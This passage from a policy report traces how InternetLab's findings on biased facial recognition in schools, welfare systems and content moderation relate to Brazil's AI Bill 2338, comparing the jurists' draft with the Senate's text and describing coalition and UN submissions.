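Extra review can also help marginalised people. A platform could list for such review activists whose opponents file many false complaints, or trans candidates whose own use of a slur the software might misclassify. According to InternetLab's *Equal treatment by platforms*, the study's recommendations aim to make these systems fairer and more transparent. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include Meta, supported the study.

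A list that protects politicians' posts from wrongful removal can also protect the posts in which they start the abuse. In the 2024 edition of MonitorA, Araújo and colleagues ask platforms to pay special attention to violent posts by public figures, because their followers may join in. If such a post waits days for an extra review, most of those followers will already have seen it.

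## From the findings to demands on Brazil's AI bill

In 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate appointed a Commission of Jurists to draft a single text to replace three earlier AI bills (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*). According to *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024), a report by the Brazilian research institute IRIS, none of the 18 jurists was Afro-Brazilian, though anti-discrimination groups made proposals at the hearings and in writing. The jurists finished in December 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced their draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

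That August the Senate created a committee to examine it alongside the other AI bills, according to the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports that the bill drew almost 200 amendments and that the committee approved a rewritten text after the parties reached a deal. The full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The official record of the bill, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators as opposed.

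The Chamber of Deputies has moved more slowly. Its special committee, chaired by Luísa Canziani with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, planned its hearings in a *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) and held 12 between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that deputies were still drafting their text and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. Congress then put off the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

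Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that by 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, and that Congress was also considering a separate bill on AI in the public sector. On 23 November, Leitão's column *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026) described Bill 2338 as stalled and blamed deputies aligned with large technology companies. The Senate's version is therefore the latest that either house has passed.

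### The jurists' draft and the Senate's text

Both versions prohibit a few uses of AI, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour. They list other uses as high-risk and impose lighter duties on the rest. The Senate changed several provisions relevant to InternetLab's research.

| Subject | Jurists' draft, 2023 | Senate's text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the risk level | Article 13: the supplier must assess it before release | Article 12: assessment is optional for most systems |
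| Live facial recognition in public places | Article 15: police need a specific federal law and a judge's permission | Article 13: prohibited, with exceptions for criminal justice and missing people |
| Monitoring of students | Article 17: high risk | Article 14: high risk, unless solely for security |
| Other biometric identification | Article 17: high risk | Article 14: high risk only for recognising emotions |
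| Eligibility for welfare | Article 17: high risk | Article 14: high risk |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Articles 22 to 26: required for high-risk systems | Article 25: required for high-risk systems |

Article 4 of the jurists' draft covered indirect discrimination, except where a practice had a reasonable and legitimate justification. A school that applies the same face-matching rule to every pupil could therefore discriminate if the software makes more errors with Black pupils, and nobody would have to prove intent. Article 12 prohibited systems that might cause direct or indirect discrimination.

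The Senate's Article 5 instead gives people a right not to suffer "unlawful or abusive" discrimination and to have such bias corrected. It still covers both direct and indirect forms, but the words "unlawful or abusive" may give companies and public bodies more room to argue that a difference in results is lawful.

The impact assessment comes closest to what InternetLab's studies found missing. The 2023 draft would require suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to describe the foreseeable risks, their likelihood and severity, and how many people they could affect. They would also have to describe their tests and safeguards, with special attention to discrimination, update the assessment over the system's life, and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. The Senate kept the duty and divided it between developers and the organisations that deploy a system, according to their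 roles.

Neither version specifically requires anyone to publish error rates by race or gender, so a school authority could produce an assessment without letting outsiders calculate whether its cameras make errors more often with Black children. A separate consumer bill might help. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill that a congressional committee approved in June 2026 requires audits to combat algorithmic discrimination.

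### Cost and complexity

Business groups worry about what these duties will cost. FIEMG (2025), the Minas Gerais industry federation, analysed how the Senate's text might affect companies and asked for clear rules that promote innovation without compromising fundamental rights. An article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued that a law meant to give firms certainty could make them less certain. The lawyers' institute IAB called the July 2024 draft extremely complex and preferred general principles with quick enforcement, because rules tied to technical standards soon go out of date.

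Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a digital rights coalition that includes InternetLab, replied in an open letter that minimum rules do not impede development. Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill, calls for facial recognition bans emerge* reports that the coalition also accused technology companies of lobbying to delay the vote, including by organising private events and trips abroad for senators.

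General principles alone would probably have changed little in the schools InternetLab studied. The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, already applied to those schools, and officials in Jaboatão dos Guararapes still saw no possible violation of human rights. A written assessment would at least have given outsiders specific claims to check.

The objection about cost is stronger for small contracts such as Xaxim's, where a specialist study could raise the price by a large percentage. Towns that buy the same software could share the supplier's technical tests, but each would still have to explain why its own schools need the cameras.

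The Senate has already reduced the burden on firms. It made the preliminary assessment optional for most systems and excluded from the high-risk list any system that performs only a narrow procedural task or does not influence a decision. But these changes also let a supplier decide that its product is not high risk without documenting why.

### Moderation and recommendation systems

Social media moderation falls almost entirely outside the bill. The jurists did not put it on their high-risk list. A 2024 Senate committee draft added large-scale automated content recommendation to the list, but senators removed it before the December vote. The final provisions of the Senate's text leave the regulation of AI used to moderate and recommend content to separate legislation.

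Platforms would therefore have no duty under this bill to publish the error rates the MonitorA team asked for, or to assess whether their software removes LGBTQ+ users' harmless posts. The Chamber passed a separate bill on competition in digital markets in early December 2026, but it does not create these duties either. Motta stresses in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* that the text prohibits any interference with moderation or freedom of expression.

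Leitão reports that deputies who oppose platform regulation often appeal to freedom of expression. The concern is reasonable where a law penalises platforms for missing abuse, since they could protect themselves by deleting more posts that are harmless. It applies less to a duty to publish error rates, which would not require platforms to delete particular posts.

### InternetLab's own contributions

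There is little evidence that InternetLab addressed the bill in its own name. A search found no submissions from it to the Commission of Jurists. Its annual report for 2023 lists work on data protection and AI but no submission to the Senate. It may still have testified to Senate or Chamber committees.

Mariana Valente, one of the 18 jurists, had been a director of InternetLab and co-wrote its study of women's privacy in Bolsa Família. She took part as an individual expert, so her membership does not make the draft InternetLab's position.

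InternetLab's most direct writing on risk classification is a book chapter by Bárbara Simão, then its research coordinator, on private companies' use of facial recognition. According to the centre, Simão discussed several cases and examined how the bills before Congress rated the technology's risk.

The rating matters because companies use facial recognition in different ways. A bank may compare a customer's photograph with the one on file to confirm a claimed identity. A shop may compare every visitor with stored images of suspected thieves. The jurists' draft put biometric identification on the high-risk list, which would clearly have covered the shop's use.

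Read literally, the Senate's text would prohibit the shop's system if it identified people live, at a distance and in a space open to the public. The prohibition would not apply if the shop ran recorded footage through the software later, and the list's only biometric entry concerns emotion recognition. That entry also exempts systems that just confirm a particular person's identity, as the bank's does.

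InternetLab has not asked for a general ban on private use. In 2020, it worked with Idec, a consumer organisation, to publish a good-practice guide for companies. Simão (2020), then at Idec, helped write it after workshops with companies and civil society groups. The guide describes good practice as an ethical and legal necessity for firms that want to innovate responsibly. InternetLab took a stricter position on classrooms, where children cannot easily refuse.

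### Coalition demands and other groups' texts

On 30 June 2022 members of the coalition sent the jurists a joint contribution. In the covering message, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) describes itself as a collective of 51 organisations and presents the text on behalf of those that signed it. InternetLab belongs to the coalition, but that does not establish that it signed or helped write the contribution.

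After Pacheco introduced the bill, Coalizão Direitos na Rede commented again in *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023). It argued that AI will perpetuate and worsen structural discrimination unless developers take active responsibility for transparency and diversity from the design stage. This argument supports a duty to assess systems before use more than a right to complain afterwards, as do the obstacles to contesting a refusal of Auxílio Emergencial.

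Other groups, including the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take My Face Out of Your Sights"), want facial recognition in public security banned entirely rather than managed, according to Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. Specialists quoted there fear the technology will increase racism and wrongful loss of liberty. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by CESeC and DPU presented to the Chamber's committee, counted 337 active police projects that could place 81 million people under surveillance.

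Authorities reply that the technology helps them fight crime. Critics cite errors such as one described by Biometric Update, in which police at a stadium in Sergipe detained a man after the software misidentified him. More accurate software could prevent some arrests like this, but it would not change where police put the cameras.

The Senate's prohibition only partly meets the campaign's demand. Its exceptions include serving arrest warrants and recapturing fugitives, which are among the main reasons Brazilian police use live facial recognition. Police could keep many of their existing cameras under these exceptions.

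Some of InternetLab's partners have also addressed Congress separately. Data Privacy Brasil submitted *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). The Senate's records include a text in which Privacy International argues that AI in education can interfere with children's rights, and that the state must provide a legal framework to protect them. Neither text's demands should be attributed to InternetLab merely because the groups have worked together.

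InternetLab's research also reached the jurists through at least one other organisation's submission, which mentions a Brazilian case study carried out with InternetLab, probably the one on Auxílio Emergencial. *Participação cidadã e regulação da inteligência artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024), published in InternetLab's journal, covers which sectors spoke at the jurists' hearings. García and Venturini both work for Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, and their views are their own.

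The question of who speaks came up again in the Senate committee. At one hearing on how to classify risk, none of the guests came from a group representing people whom a misclassified system might harm. Senado Federal lists four guests: a representative of a software industry association; a representative of Conselho Digital, a technology industry group; a consultant to a business movement; and the founder of a startup. Other hearings had different guests.

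### The two submissions to the United Nations

InternetLab made its clearest demand on facial recognition in 2023, when it joined Privacy International and Data Privacy Brasil in recommending to the UN Human Rights Committee that there be no facial recognition in classrooms and strong safeguards when schools buy technology. The committee monitors how states comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

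According to Data Privacy Brasil, the submission drew on both InternetLab's school study and Data Privacy Brasil's own project about AI in the classroom, and covered other educational applications as well as facial recognition.

InternetLab says the UN Human Rights Committee took the groups' observations into account in its final report of June 2023. The Committee adopted its conclusions on 20 July, according to its *Concluding observations on the third periodic report of Brazil* (2023). InternetLab does not quote a passage in which the Committee repeats the call to keep facial recognition out of classrooms, so its account doesn't show that the Committee made that recommendation or that InternetLab changed the Committee's mind.

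InternetLab presented its findings on school facial recognition and Auxílio Emergencial in another submission, to the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, an independent expert who was consulting on AI and racial discrimination. In the resulting report, *Formas contemporáneas de racismo, discriminación racial, xenofobia y formas conexas de intolerancia* (2024), Ashwini K. P. argues that the assumption that technology is objective and neutral allows AI to perpetuate racial discrimination. InternetLab's two cases fit that argument, but so do many others, so this does not show that its submission influenced the rapporteur.

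### Facial recognition in schools under the bill

InternetLab's March 2023 school study recommended prior impact studies, which no authority had reported doing. The UN submission later called for a legal ban on facial recognition in classrooms. An authority could keep its cameras after completing an impact study, but not under a ban.

The bill's rule on monitoring students did not originate with InternetLab's research. The jurists had finished their work three months before InternetLab published the study, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law had already listed some educational uses as high-risk. No known document connects the study to the Senate's later changes to the rule.

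Under the Senate's Article 14, a system that takes attendance would probably be high risk because it monitors students. The authority and its supplier would then have to carry out an impact assessment. The supplier might argue that the system is exempt because taking attendance is a narrow procedural task. That argument is weak if the school uses the attendance records to alert child protection officials, or if absences can affect a family's Bolsa Família payment. The high-risk list also separately includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public assistance.

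The exception for security leaves a larger gap. A school that uses cameras only to keep strangers out could fall outside the entry on students, even though it scans the same children's faces. An authority like Jaboatão, which gave InternetLab inconsistent accounts of its system's purpose, could choose the description that carries fewer duties. Even then, the bill's separate rules for public bodies that use biometrics might require an assessment.

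The Senate's text does not clearly ban facial recognition in schools. Its prohibition covers live identification at a distance in places open to the public, which classrooms normally are not. Photographing a whole class, as Paraná does, also differs from continuously scanning a crowd. A camera facing the street outside a school gate would be closer to the prohibited use.

People who favour a ban can cite Paraná, whose impact report left out bias, as a reason to distrust assessments. The bill would require assessments to cover discrimination, so a report like Paraná's should fail, but someone would still have to read it and act on it. According to Jornal Empresas e Negócios, the Senate's text assigns enforcement to a national system of regulators, which the government has proposed to create through a complementary bill.

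A ban would not depend on an authority judging its own project honestly, but it would also rule out a system that a town had tested on its own pupils and that families had freely accepted. The jurists proposed a compromise in Article 21 of their draft, which would require a public body to stop using a high-risk system if it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the assessment.

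Existing law can stop such a project. ANPD, the data protection agency, did not need proof that the software was biased to issue its order against Paraná. The project lacked a legal basis, and a better impact assessment would not have supplied one.
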